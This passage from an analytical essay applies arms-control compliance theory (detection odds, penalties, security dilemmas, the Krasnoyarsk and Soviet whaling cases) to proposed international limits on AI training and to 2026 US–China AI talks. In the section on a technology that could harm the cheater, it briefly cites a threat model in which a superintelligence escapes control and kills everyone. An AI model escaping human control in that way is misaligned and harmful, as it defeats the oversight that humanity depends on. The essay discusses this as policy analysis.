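and it pays whenever *p* is below *G* / (*G* + *P*).

If a government would gain 4 units from undetected cheating and lose 1 if discovered, cheating is worthwhile unless the chance of discovery is at least 80 per cent. If it would lose 12, the threshold falls to 25 per cent. Inspectors who catch one cheater in three would therefore deter cheating with the larger loss but fall far short with the smaller one. Fred Iklé examined the same problem without mathematics in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), written for RAND, an American research institute. He asked whether the risk of detection would deter a violator who did not also expect the consequences to outweigh the gains.

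Deterrence is harder if the cheater keeps its gain after discovery. Cheating is then worthwhile whenever *p* is below *G* / *P*. If the gain is 4, a penalty of 1 won't deter cheating even when discovery is certain, and a penalty of 12 will deter it only if the chance of discovery is at least one third. The planners of the Krasnoyarsk radar may have reasoned roughly like this, since they would have kept the savings from not building in the Arctic even if the radar was discovered.

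### The length of the programme

Most secret programmes run for years, and other states may discover them in any of those years. If the chance of discovery is 10 per cent a year, other states will discover 19 per cent of two-year programmes (1 − 0.9²) and about 65 per cent of ten-year ones (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The last two columns of the table give the yearly chance of discovery needed to deter a state whose gain is 4.

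| Length of programme | Discovered at 10% a year | Yearly chance needed, penalty of 12 | Yearly chance needed, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 19% | 13% | 55% |
| 5 years | 41% | 6% | 28% |
| 10 years | 65% | 3% | 15% |

With the heavy penalty, a 10 per cent yearly chance of detection deters the five-year and ten-year programmes but not the two-year one, and with the light penalty it deters none of them.

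Discovery also has to come early enough for other states to respond. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) notes that inspectors who find a forbidden AI model after its makers have trained and copied it are too late to give warning. If other states need a year to respond, inspectors must discover a programme at least a year before it ends. With a 10 per cent chance of discovery each year, they would do so for 10 per cent of two-year programmes and 61 per cent of ten-year ones. Needing a year to respond therefore nearly halves the protection against short programmes but hardly affects the protection against long ones.

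### What the model leaves out

The yearly chance of discovery is unlikely to stay constant. It may rise as a programme hires more people and buys more equipment, or fall as the cheater learns what inspectors look for. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models a race between ways of hiding nuclear weapons work and ways of finding it. It sets concealment at 20 and detection at 50 today, on an abstract scale. Concealment then improves smoothly, helped by commercial technology, while detection improves in jumps that usually follow a crisis, as the Additional Protocol followed the discoveries in Iraq. The scores are assumptions, and Allison and Herzog offer the model to organise thinking, not as a forecast.

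They also describe more choices than cheating or complying. Using the political scientist Vipin Narang's categories, they distinguish states that hedge, by developing lawful civilian technology that would shorten the path to a bomb, from states that hide a weapons programme and states that sprint for a weapon. A state that fears imminent exposure may switch from hiding to sprinting, so better detection can speed up a programme that it fails to stop.

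The simple model treats the state as a single decision-maker, which does not fit the Soviet whaling fleets well. A captain had more to fear from missing his production target than from breaking the rules, so it was in his interest to cheat at almost any risk of the ministry finding out, regardless of what the Soviet Union as a whole stood to lose.

The model also assumes that nobody accuses an honest state. If a state that complies still faces a chance *f* of suffering the penalty, complying is worth −*f* × *P* instead of zero, and cheating is the better choice when *p* is below (*G* + *f* × *P*) / (*G* + *P*). With a gain of 4, a penalty of 12 and a one-in-ten chance of a false accusation, the threshold rises from 25 to about 33 per cent. Iraq after 1995 is an extreme example of a state with less to lose by cheating, because other governments went on treating it as a cheater although it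 had abandoned its nuclear programme.

### Relative gains and the fear of being the only one to comply

The state modelled so far cares only about its own gains and losses. A state that cares about relative gains also counts a rival's loss as a benefit. Suppose that the rival loses 4 if the cheating goes undetected, and that discovery starts an arms race in which the rival loses 8 and the cheater loses 12. If the cheater values each unit of the rival's loss at half a unit of its own gain, undetected cheating is worth 4 + 2 = 6 and discovery is a loss of only 12 − 4 = 8. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 25 per cent to 6/14, or 43 per cent. If the cheater values the rival's loss as highly as its own gain, this threshold is 8/12, or 67 per cent. Inspectors with a 40 per cent chance of success would therefore deter a state indifferent to its rival's losses, but neither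 of these two.

Relative gains also affect which treaties a state wants. If a state subtracts half of its rival's gain from its own, an agreement worth 2 to the state and 5 to its rival is worth 2 − 2.5 = −0.5. The state would rather have no agreement, so if diplomatic pressure pushes it to join, it has little reason to care whether its cheating destroys the treaty.

Fear works differently, because even a state with no wish to get ahead may cheat if it expects others to. Suppose that being the only one to comply would cost a state 12. A secret programme of its own would spare it that loss even if others discovered the programme, since both sides would then arm openly. If the state believes there is a chance *q* that its rival is cheating, it does better to cheat when *p* is below (*G* + 12*q*) / (*G* + *P*). With a gain of 4 and a penalty of 12, the results are:

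| Believed chance that the rival is cheating | Cheating pays if the chance of discovery is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 25% | 44% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 100% | 100% |

Two states that would both comply if they trusted each other can both end up cheating, a trap scholars call a security dilemma. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) summarises older research on this dilemma, which held that one side's fear of cheating could start an arms race even between states with no real conflict of interest. Governments can spread such fear even when the other side is complying, as the KGB did in its briefings to Soviet weapons scientists. Better inspection raises the chance of catching a cheater and also lowers each side's suspicion of the other.

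Most academic work starts from a similar game, the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual compliance to mutual cheating. If the players meet repeatedly, each can punish the other's cheating in later rounds, which can make compliance worthwhile. Xinyuan Dai observes in the journal *World Politics* that this repeated game has shaped most research on international institutions since the mid-1980s. On this view, institutions help by telling states who has complied, which states need to know before they can retaliate. Theorists have paid much less attention to how each institution gets its information.

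### Iklé on what follows detection

Iklé thought governments were paying too much attention to detection. In January 1961, when the debate over a nuclear test ban was largely about how to detect secret tests, he published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that a state would cheat even if detection was very likely, as long as it thought it could discourage, circumvent or absorb the reaction. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts 2001) quotes the article at length.

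He gave several reasons to expect a weak reaction. The injured government might value other policies more than punishing one violation. World opinion would not help much because "memory is so short". Economic and political sanctions would work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and would be hard for governments to keep up.

Iklé divided military responses to violations into restorative and punitive measures. Restorative measures return the military balance to what it would have been without the treaty, for instance when the injured side resumes its own tests. In the inspection model, a purely restorative response is a penalty of zero, so cheating is worthwhile unless discovery is certain. Iklé described the cheater's position as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punitive measures leave the violator worse off than if it had complied, but they require the injured state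 to spend more on defence and accept a more dangerous arms competition. Iklé called this a "double sacrifice", and a violator may doubt that the injured state will make it.

The whaling case fits Iklé's argument well, since the Commission recorded "massive evidence" of illegal catches in 1965 and did nothing. Krasnoyarsk fits less well, because the United States got the radar removed without a double sacrifice, by refusing to conclude a new strategic arms treaty until it was gone. A government can therefore penalize a violator by withholding something the violator wants, if there is such a thing.

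The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, still shares Iklé's worry. It argues that Washington is usually "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The American response to the Krasnoyarsk radar only partly supports this. President Reagan publicly accused Moscow within a year of the radar's discovery, but his government never suspended any part of the ABM Treaty.

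According to Roberts, in the forty years after Iklé wrote, the United States joined more than 30 arms control measures, many with their own bodies for handling complaints, and the UN Security Council became the place of last resort. Roberts credits these institutions with making it easier to build coalitions against violators. But he points out that a breach of a treaty with many members may threaten only a few of them. Middle Eastern members of the NPT showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members showed little interest in Iraq's.

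He reports that an American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, credited sanctions with helping to move North Korea towards a settlement in the 1990s. North Korea has since left the NPT and built a bomb, so the example is less convincing now.

### Chayes and Chayes on why most states comply

Penalties matter much less in *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993). They think that governments rarely decide to break a treaty after weighing the gains against the risks. Reconsidering every commitment takes time and staff, so officials normally follow the rule once it exists. Governments also help write the treaties they join, so the terms are likely to suit them, and they feel some obligation to obey the law.

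Chayes and Chayes start from the working assumption that states tend to comply with treaties, though they say nobody can prove it. They doubt that anyone could count compliance across all treaties, and ask how Iraq's respect for its border with Turkey should weigh against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They prefer this assumption because it draws attention to remedies that governments actually use.

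In their view, most apparent violations have three other causes. Treaty language may be ambiguous. A government may lack the money or expertise to do what it promised. And large changes take time, so a state may be moving towards compliance without having reached it. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on gases that damage the ozone layer, only about half had fully met its requirement to report their consumption. Most of those that had failed were developing countries that needed technical help, so threatening them would have achieved little.

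Chayes and Chayes also describe a rule change that made compliance much easier to check. From 1954, treaties limited how much oil a tanker could discharge on a voyage, but nobody could easily measure this at sea, and members remained dissatisfied with compliance. In 1978 governments instead required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, which port officials could check, and nearly all new tankers complied. In the inspection model, the new rule raised *p* from a low figure to nearly 1 without increasing the penalty.

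Their main exception is the Krasnoyarsk radar, which they accept was a deliberate violation, though they call the other Soviet violations alleged by Washington contestable. They also count the case as a success for persuasion, because years of having to justify the radar left Moscow with no defence except an open breach. They think the United States was right to stay in the treaty, since the radar did not threaten its central bargain against nationwide missile defence.

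The Soviet Union had earlier built similar radars up to 400 kilometres from its borders, arguably too far inland, and Washington had not reacted. Some observers thought this encouraged the Soviets to choose Krasnoyarsk. If they were right, tolerating small breaches can encourage larger ones, even when each small breach does little harm. This remains unproven, because Soviet insiders' accounts stress construction costs as the reason for the choice.

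Whaling is a much more serious problem for Chayes and Chayes. In a footnote they wrote that members of the whaling convention had "complied fully" with the quotas, and that whale numbers crashed because the quotas were too high. Their article appeared in the spring of 1993, and Alexei Yablokov revealed the Soviet fraud that November. Their point about the high quotas still stands, but they mistook faked catch reports for compliance, and anyone who judges compliance from what governments report can make the same mistake. The Soviet fleets understood the rules and could have obeyed them, so neither ambiguity nor incapacity explains their cheating.

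### Downs, Rocke and Barsoom on treaties that require little

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that governments generally comply with treaties, but dispute the conclusion that enforcement therefore matters little. They imagine a school board member who learns that orchestras play as accurately after a 75 per cent cut in rehearsals as orchestras elsewhere. She decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, without noticing that the orchestras now choose easier music. Governments likewise avoid signing treaties they expect members to break.

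Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty brings larger benefits, but the temptation to cheat grows faster. In their example, two countries would each charge 100 per cent tariffs without an agreement. If one breaks an agreement to cut tariffs, the other retaliates by raising its own for a set number of periods. With an interest rate of 5 per cent, two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut deeper than 37.19 per cent. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but most versions of the game would produce the same pattern.

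They find little depth in real agreements. The 1972 interim agreement on offensive weapons froze American and Soviet land-based missile launchers at roughly the numbers each side already had or was building. The later SALT II treaty allowed a 40 per cent increase in land-based missiles carrying several warheads. Most of the early cuts in ozone-damaging gases came before the Montreal Protocol took effect. World trade rules went deeper in the 1990s, and enforcement became stronger too. Under the old rules, a country that lost a case could veto the ruling, but now the ruling stands unless every member rejects it.

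The INF Treaty and START I are the hardest cases for this argument, because both made deep cuts without specifying a punishment for violations. Downs and colleagues admit there is no easy answer, but suggest that the treaties demanded less than they appear to, because the Soviet political system that had built the weapons was disappearing. The American charge that Russia's 9M729 missile violated the INF Treaty, if true, supports their explanation, since it would mean that a later Russian government wanted a weapon the treaty banned.

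Their theory fits the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned a weapon that the Soviet military had worked on for decades and set no penalty for keeping it. The Soviet violation at Krasnoyarsk is harder to explain, because complying required little more than building a radar in a more expensive place. Even a rule that requires little can fail if its members expect no penalty for breaking it.

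Downs and colleagues also use the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s to argue that some violations are plainly deliberate. Japan and Italy, for example, built cruisers about a fifth larger than they had announced. The United States missed most of the Japanese violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from acting on those it knew about or suspected. Clearer wording or technical assistance would not have solved these problems.

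### Coe and Vaynman on checks that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman argue that states seldom agree to limit arms because inspectors who look for banned weapons also learn other things that would help their side in a war. They don't think fear of cheating is a sufficient explanation, because a state can prove it is complying by allowing inspections.

In their model, one state may arm and the other may watch it, attack it or arm in response. An agreement saves both of them the costs of arming and conflict, and the watching state can share this saving as a reward for compliance. Leaving out a small discount for future payoffs, the potential cheater complies if

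[*λ* + *τ* × (1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λ* × *W* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon, *τ* is the chance that the other side notices the work if no weapon results, *S* is the reward the cheater would lose, *W* is the value of having the weapon, and *k* is the cost of the work.

Suppose *S* is 10, *W* is 60 and *k* is 1. If the chance of quick success is 10 per cent, the other side needs at least a 44 per cent chance of noticing. If it is 15 per cent, the other side needs at least 76 per cent. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. It is higher for states that already have the relevant skills, because they could finish sooner.

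They also set a maximum level of openness, the security requirement. Above it, the watching state learns so much that it would do better to attack or out-arm the other state than to keep the agreement. If the maximum were 60 per cent in the example, a deal would be possible in the first case but not where the chance of success is 15 per cent. They conclude that without this maximum, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, and inspections would never need to be perfect.

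The minimum and maximum depend on what is being limited and on the state. Checking a ban on making fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for bombs, requires visits to a few large plants. Checking a ban on turning that material into weapons would require visits to many military bases, because the work is small in scale and easy to disguise. A secretive country also has more to lose from inspections, because visitors can learn things that are public elsewhere. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies a related problem, governments' reluctance to give up valuable civilian uses of a technology in order to limit military ones. Daley illustrates their work by contrasting a missile silo, which is easy to recognise, with a fermenter, which may be producing beer, vaccines or germs. He expects AI data centres to fall somewhere between the two.

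Coe and Vaynman test their theory on arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weak, while Britain resisted them because they might expose its own weaknesses. The powers did limit large warships, which spies could count. Coe and Vaynman consider this the period's most successful agreement, but Downs and colleagues say the naval treaty had more compliance problems than any other. One of their examples is the Japanese battleship *Yamato*, which was 95 per cent heavier than announced. That casts doubt on Coe and Vaynman's view that spies could reliably check the largest ships.

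How much openness governments accept is also a political judgment. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a full nuclear test ban and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could say how often an earthquake might look like a test, but not how much doubt a government should accept.

Political change can alter that judgment. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make agreements between adversaries possible. That fits the INF Treaty, which Gorbachev accepted with inspections after earlier talks had failed.

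Of the four cases, the biological convention fits the theory best, since fears of spying and of lost trade secrets helped keep inspections out of it. Iraq fits only in part. Coe and Vaynman argue that it obstructed inspectors because it thought Washington would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam, rather than because it had something to hide. This is plausible for the late 1990s, but until 1995 Iraq was also hiding its crash plan for a nuclear bomb. Whaling fits worst, because Moscow resisted observers on its factory ships for years to hide its fraud, although they could have learned little of military use there.

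### Carnegie and Carson on violations that states keep quiet

A state that discovers a violation may decide not to reveal it. Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this a disclosure dilemma, and Coe and Vaynman summarise the two risks of disclosure. Revealing the evidence may weaken other members' reasons to comply, and it may show the cheater how it was caught, which makes the next violation harder to find. In the inspection model, publishing the evidence can raise *q*, each state's suspicion that others are cheating, and lower *p*, the chance of discovery.

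Krasnoyarsk fits this theory, because Moscow already knew that American satellites could see the station, so Washington could make the accusation without revealing much about its intelligence sources. The biological weapons case fits less well. Britain and the United States kept their 1990 protest private mainly to protect Gorbachev, and the theory as summarised covers other members' behaviour and intelligence sources, but not political concerns like this one.

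Withholding evidence also weakens the public case for a penalty. Iklé thought the public must see the evidence as authoritative and impartial. Roberts describes how American claims lost credibility after the unproven "yellow rain" charge, and again after the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan in 1998 without persuading critics that the plant had made weapons. He adds that allies sometimes find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to help punish the violator.

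A cheater therefore weighs the chance that others will both detect the violation and act on it. Suppose rival states would detect 40 per cent of violations but respond to only half of those. The cheater then faces a 20 per cent chance of a penalty. If the gain from cheating is 4 and the penalty is 12, the expected penalty is 2.4, which is too small to deter the cheater. It would be 4.8, enough to deter, if rivals responded to every violation they detected.

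## Whether states would have the same reasons to cheat on AI limits

Whether cheating is worthwhile depends partly on what the cheater hopes to gain. The Soviet and Iraqi governments wanted weapons, cheaper construction and more whale products, so their motives may not apply to AI.

The model agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban AI training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and restrict research that brings superintelligence closer. Daley discusses a weaker arrangement, in which the United States and China would declare large runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Neither government has accepted either proposal.

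### Belief that the rival is cheating

KGB officers told Soviet weapons scientists that the Americans had a secret germ programme, and the scientists had no way to check. American officials are already suspicious of Chinese AI. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and blamed them for cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

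The American and Chinese governments can now test the models that companies in the other country release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind American ones. A ban would remove much of this evidence, because if nobody released stronger models, neither government could tell from released models how far a secret project had got.

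As a remedy for this, the MIRI Technical Governance Team discusses having an international authority run a closely supervised "shadow" project, using only as many chips as it thought a cheater could hide, to learn what a secret project might achieve. The post's author is undecided and writes that the idea sometimes sounds like proposing that "the good guys should chase a ghost off of a cliff". If each government ran its own shadow project at home, each would have a new reason to suspect the other, as with defensive research under the Biological Weapons Convention.

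### Civilian work as cover

Biopreparat used a small share of civilian work as cover, whereas most AI work is civilian. Daley points out that the same cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Secrecy would also attract less notice, because AI companies routinely keep their methods secret for commercial reasons.

A limit on the size of training runs would make civilian cover less useful because, unlike the biological convention, it would apply whatever the purpose. With the threshold that Scher and colleagues propose, a run of 10²⁵ operations would be a violation whether the developer wanted a medical assistant or a weapon. Inspectors would need to establish only the run's size, much as the Americans who visited Gomel needed to establish only where the radars stood.

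The limits on research would be harder to apply. The MIRI team admits it lacks a "good, specific, and operationalized definition" of the research it wants to restrict. Its draft category includes work that makes AI systems more capable or lets them use less computation. The team imagines OpenAI becoming a company that only builds products from existing models, with a few American and Chinese auditors inside. Such a company would still want to make its products cheaper to run, and engineers working on that might also find ways to make training cheaper. The auditors would then have to judge what the engineers intended, as the British and American teams had to in Russia.

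### Production targets

Soviet whalers broke the rules partly to meet production targets. AI developers also have targets, some of which conflict with the proposed limits. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post (jacquesthibs, 2026), reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

How much such goals would tempt developers to cheat depends on what an agreement left legal. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that a cap on computation would not stop progress, because developers could still improve their data and algorithms. A firm could therefore keep competing legally, unlike a whaling captain in an area with few legal whales. If the agreement also banned research into better algorithms, as MIRI proposes, firms could compete only on products made from old models and would have more reason to cheat.

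Finke also expects companies to exploit any rule for loosening the cap. If governments promised to raise it once developers met some safety condition, companies would work hard to satisfy the condition whether or not AI had become safer. Soviet whaling fleets similarly counted rotten whales towards their targets.

The whaling ministry both set the targets and employed the inspectors. An AI agreement with foreign auditors would separate those jobs, but a government could still be reluctant to punish its own companies. After the November summit in Shenzhen, President Donald Trump said he was open to "reasonable" rules but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

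### Convenience

The Krasnoyarsk planners broke a rule to save money on construction, and many more people could be tempted to break AI limits for convenience. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, which are four and five times the proposed limit. Developers could therefore break the limit just by repeating past training runs.

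The agreement would also ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which many universities and companies could afford.

Obeying the rules would also be inconvenient. The MIRI team notes that switching chips off is the simplest way to prove they are not training a forbidden model, but then nobody can use them. Chips that could classify their own work would avoid this loss, but the team expects them to take years to develop. Until then, inspectors would need continuing physical access to data centres.

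Some owners would probably evade these rules without intending to build a superintelligence. Clearer rules and technical help, the remedies Chayes and Chayes propose, would suit such cases better than heavy penalties. Inspectors would still have to distinguish minor violations from those that were part of a serious project.

### A ministry or firm acting apart from the diplomats

The Soviet Foreign Ministry gave way to the defence minister over what to tell the West about Sverdlovsk. An AI agreement would involve more organisations with conflicting interests. Daley notes that states would make the commitment, but laboratories, cloud providers, chip manufacturers, export-control authorities and intelligence agencies would carry out much of it. Each has its own secrets and incentives.

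The Soviet state owned the institutes that violated the Biological Weapons Convention, whereas private companies do much of the most advanced AI work. A company might break an AI limit without its government's knowledge. A government that wanted the limit to hold would have good reason to help inspectors. But officials might prefer not to ask what their companies were doing, and could blame a company if inspectors found a violation.

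The officials negotiating on AI do not control all the work that an agreement might cover. The first US–China AI dialogue took place within trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Treasury led the American side, but it does not run the armed forces or write the chip export rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly described differences with the commerce secretary over those rules, though in November he played them down, saying that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions".

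### What a lead might be worth

None of the four violations offered the cheater lasting superiority over its main rival. Some people think AI could. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump told reporters on 20 November, abbreviating "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI. Daley accepts that a large enough lead might bring a durable and decisive advantage, so he calls the analogy with arms control "methodological, not strategic". Old treaties offer lessons about checking compliance, but some rested partly on both sides accepting that they were equals and could destroy each other. Rivals who each hope for a monopoly may not accept anything similar.

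A larger prize makes cheating harder to deter and also affects who would sign. Daley argues that a leader who expected a lasting advantage would have no incentive to take part in monitoring, while a country that was behind might welcome it. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its technological lead under their agreement. If the United States were confident of winning, it would therefore be more likely to refuse to sign than to sign and cheat.

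China might gain less from cheating than MIRI's imagined critic supposes. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind American ones, instead of six to seven, if they could not follow them closely. They follow by, for example, training on the output of American models or adopting methods that American companies have already proved. If a treaty stopped work at the frontier, a secret Chinese project would have nobody to follow. A secret American project would lose less, because American developers already work without a leader to copy. On these estimates, the United States would find it easier than China to profit from cheating secretly. However, the estimates describe an open race, and China could still spy on a secret American project.

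AI projects might also take less time to complete than the older violations did, which would leave other states less time to discover them. Finke reports that the fastest-built large AI data centre took about four months. American officials had expected the Krasnoyarsk radar to take about six years.

### A technology that could harm the cheater

A government that builds germ weapons or a nuclear bomb expects its enemies to suffer the effects. MIRI's researchers think that a superintelligence would probably escape control and kill everyone, including its makers. A government that believed this would have a reason to comply with AI limits even if it were sure nobody would catch it cheating.

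Suppose a cheating government values a successful secret project at 4 and losing control of the AI at −100. If it puts the chance of losing control at 1 per cent, the project is worth 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 100, or about 3. At 10 per cent, it is worth −6.4. The project stops being worthwhile when the government's estimate of the risk reaches just under 4 per cent.

This reason to comply weakens if a state thinks its rival is cheating. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that nobody can control superintelligence, whoever builds it. If the rival is secretly building it, a state that complies has an expected loss of 10 from that danger alone. If the state cheats too, it faces the same danger but might also get the prize, so its expected loss is 6.4. Scher and colleagues cite Elon Musk as indicating that he joined the race because it would happen without him.

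If the rival is complying, though, complying is worth 0 and cheating is worth −6.4. Game theorists call this an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does best by complying as long as it is confident that the other will.

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The assurance game supports both arguments only if each government believes the danger is large.

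### Disagreement about the danger

Leaders do not agree on how dangerous the technology is. At the Shenzhen summit in November, Trump called it "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. On the figures above, a leader who thinks the risk is 10 per cent would have no reason to cheat on a rival who complies, but a leader who thinks it is 1 per cent would.

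Chinese officials have also sent mixed signals. That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. But the article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as only the journal's view. His impression is that Chinese AI companies are starting to take human-level AI seriously, but not superintelligence.

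Americans also disagree. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over an AI a thousand times smarter than people. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and called for a ban on superintelligence. An election could therefore change a government's view of the danger during an agreement meant to last for decades.

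The Soviet case is a reason not to rely on fear to deter cheating. Soviet scientists made weapons from smallpox and plague, which spread from person to person and could have reached Soviet cities. The programme continued even after the deaths in Sverdlovsk.

The parallel is limited. Anthrax does not normally spread between people, so Soviet leaders could treat the deaths as a local accident that better filters would prevent. Anyone who believed that AI could kill everyone could not dismiss the danger that way. But Soviet officials knew their weapons were dangerous and still seem to have trusted their own precautions, and AI developers might do the same.

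Finke offers a more hopeful precedent, arguing that leaders in the 1960s feared nuclear war enough to accept checks they might otherwise have found too expensive or intrusive. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or more. Finke assumes that governments willing to negotiate limits on AI would fear AI about as much as those leaders feared nuclear war.

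But NPT inspections applied mainly to states without nuclear weapons. Fear of nuclear war helped produce the treaty, but for about twenty years it did not lead the two strongest powers to accept inspections of their own weapons.

### American and Chinese statements since September 2026

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, chaired the first AI dialogue in September, according to the Taiwanese newspaper UDN (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*). The two sides agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents and to meet again before the end of the year. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would resume by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

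On 28 September Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was willing to continue the exchanges as part of a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". He also said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

In a speech in November, Bessent said he wanted to prevent misunderstandings and expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik. He also said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences on AI, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

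The China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) accused Washington of calling for cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. Four days later, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. If Washington now proposed a cap on AI training, Beijing might see it as another attempt to keep China behind.

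Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Trump announced "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations", but he also opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

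VOA reported that Trump and Xi's understanding on military AI did not appear in any written statement released after their talks. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two governments have yet to decide which military actions count as "major" and how much human involvement is enough. Until they do, neither side can show that the other has broken the agreement. The US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, had announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command. It is not yet clear what the understanding would forbid that command to do.

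Bessent said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States "must stay ahead". The understanding looks like a shallow agreement by Downs and colleagues' definition, because neither side has said it will give up anything it had planned. Compliance with it would be little evidence of whether either government would obey a limit on training.

UDN reported that the next round of talks would take place on 27 November. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the two sides should discuss next, still described the meeting as due that month. The incident channel may help each government hear the other's explanation before assuming the worst. The commission under the ABM Treaty had a similar purpose, but it could not settle the dispute over Krasnoyarsk. The dialogue has not yet produced any limit on training AI, so there is no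 such limit to cheat on.

### What people conclude about AI limits

MIRI's imagined critic concludes that a binding limit would restrain only honest governments. Bessent's position has a similar practical result, though his argument was about competition and cyberattacks rather than broken treaties. He told CNBC that the best defence against Chinese models was for American laboratories "to continue at the frontier".

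Past cheating supports the critic's conclusion only if an honest country would lose heavily by holding back. ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow its AI development without an agreement and probably keep its lead, since Chinese developers would have less to copy. Restrictions on computing power or research methods would shrink that lead, but longer safety tests before release might widen it.

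Scher and colleagues are less optimistic about a complete halt. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They agree with the critic that restraint by cautious governments alone would fail, but conclude that a halt should cover every country.

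Wasil and colleagues infer from the Soviet biological programme, among other cases, that an AI agreement would need strong checks. They expect governments to accept more openness if they think the risks are greater. The biological and whaling violations took a long time to discover, which supports the case for strong checks, but inspectors in Iraq and satellites over Siberia did not deter the cheating there.

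Daley favours checks too, but warns that improving them could make agreement harder. A government that fears spying will restrict what inspectors see, which leaves the other side less certain. Opponents of the agreement can then use the uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of spying. Daley takes an example from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Opponents of a test ban assumed that a country could easily muffle an underground nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large cavity, and said that any remaining risk was unacceptable. Supporters stressed how difficult this would be. Daley expects similar disputes about AI and adds that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists".

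The MIRI team thinks shared fear could supply that interest. It expects leaders who believed that superintelligence would probably kill everybody to accept invasive inspections and spend billions of dollars improving them. They would also threaten to destroy the AI infrastructure of any country that could not prove it was complying, which the team calls "verification at gunpoint". The team admits that the political will for the agreement it proposes does not exist today.

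Finke writes that if the parties cannot stop each other's AI development, the great powers would comply with limits mainly to protect their reputations. He considers reputation especially valuable if countries with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other, which is uncertain.

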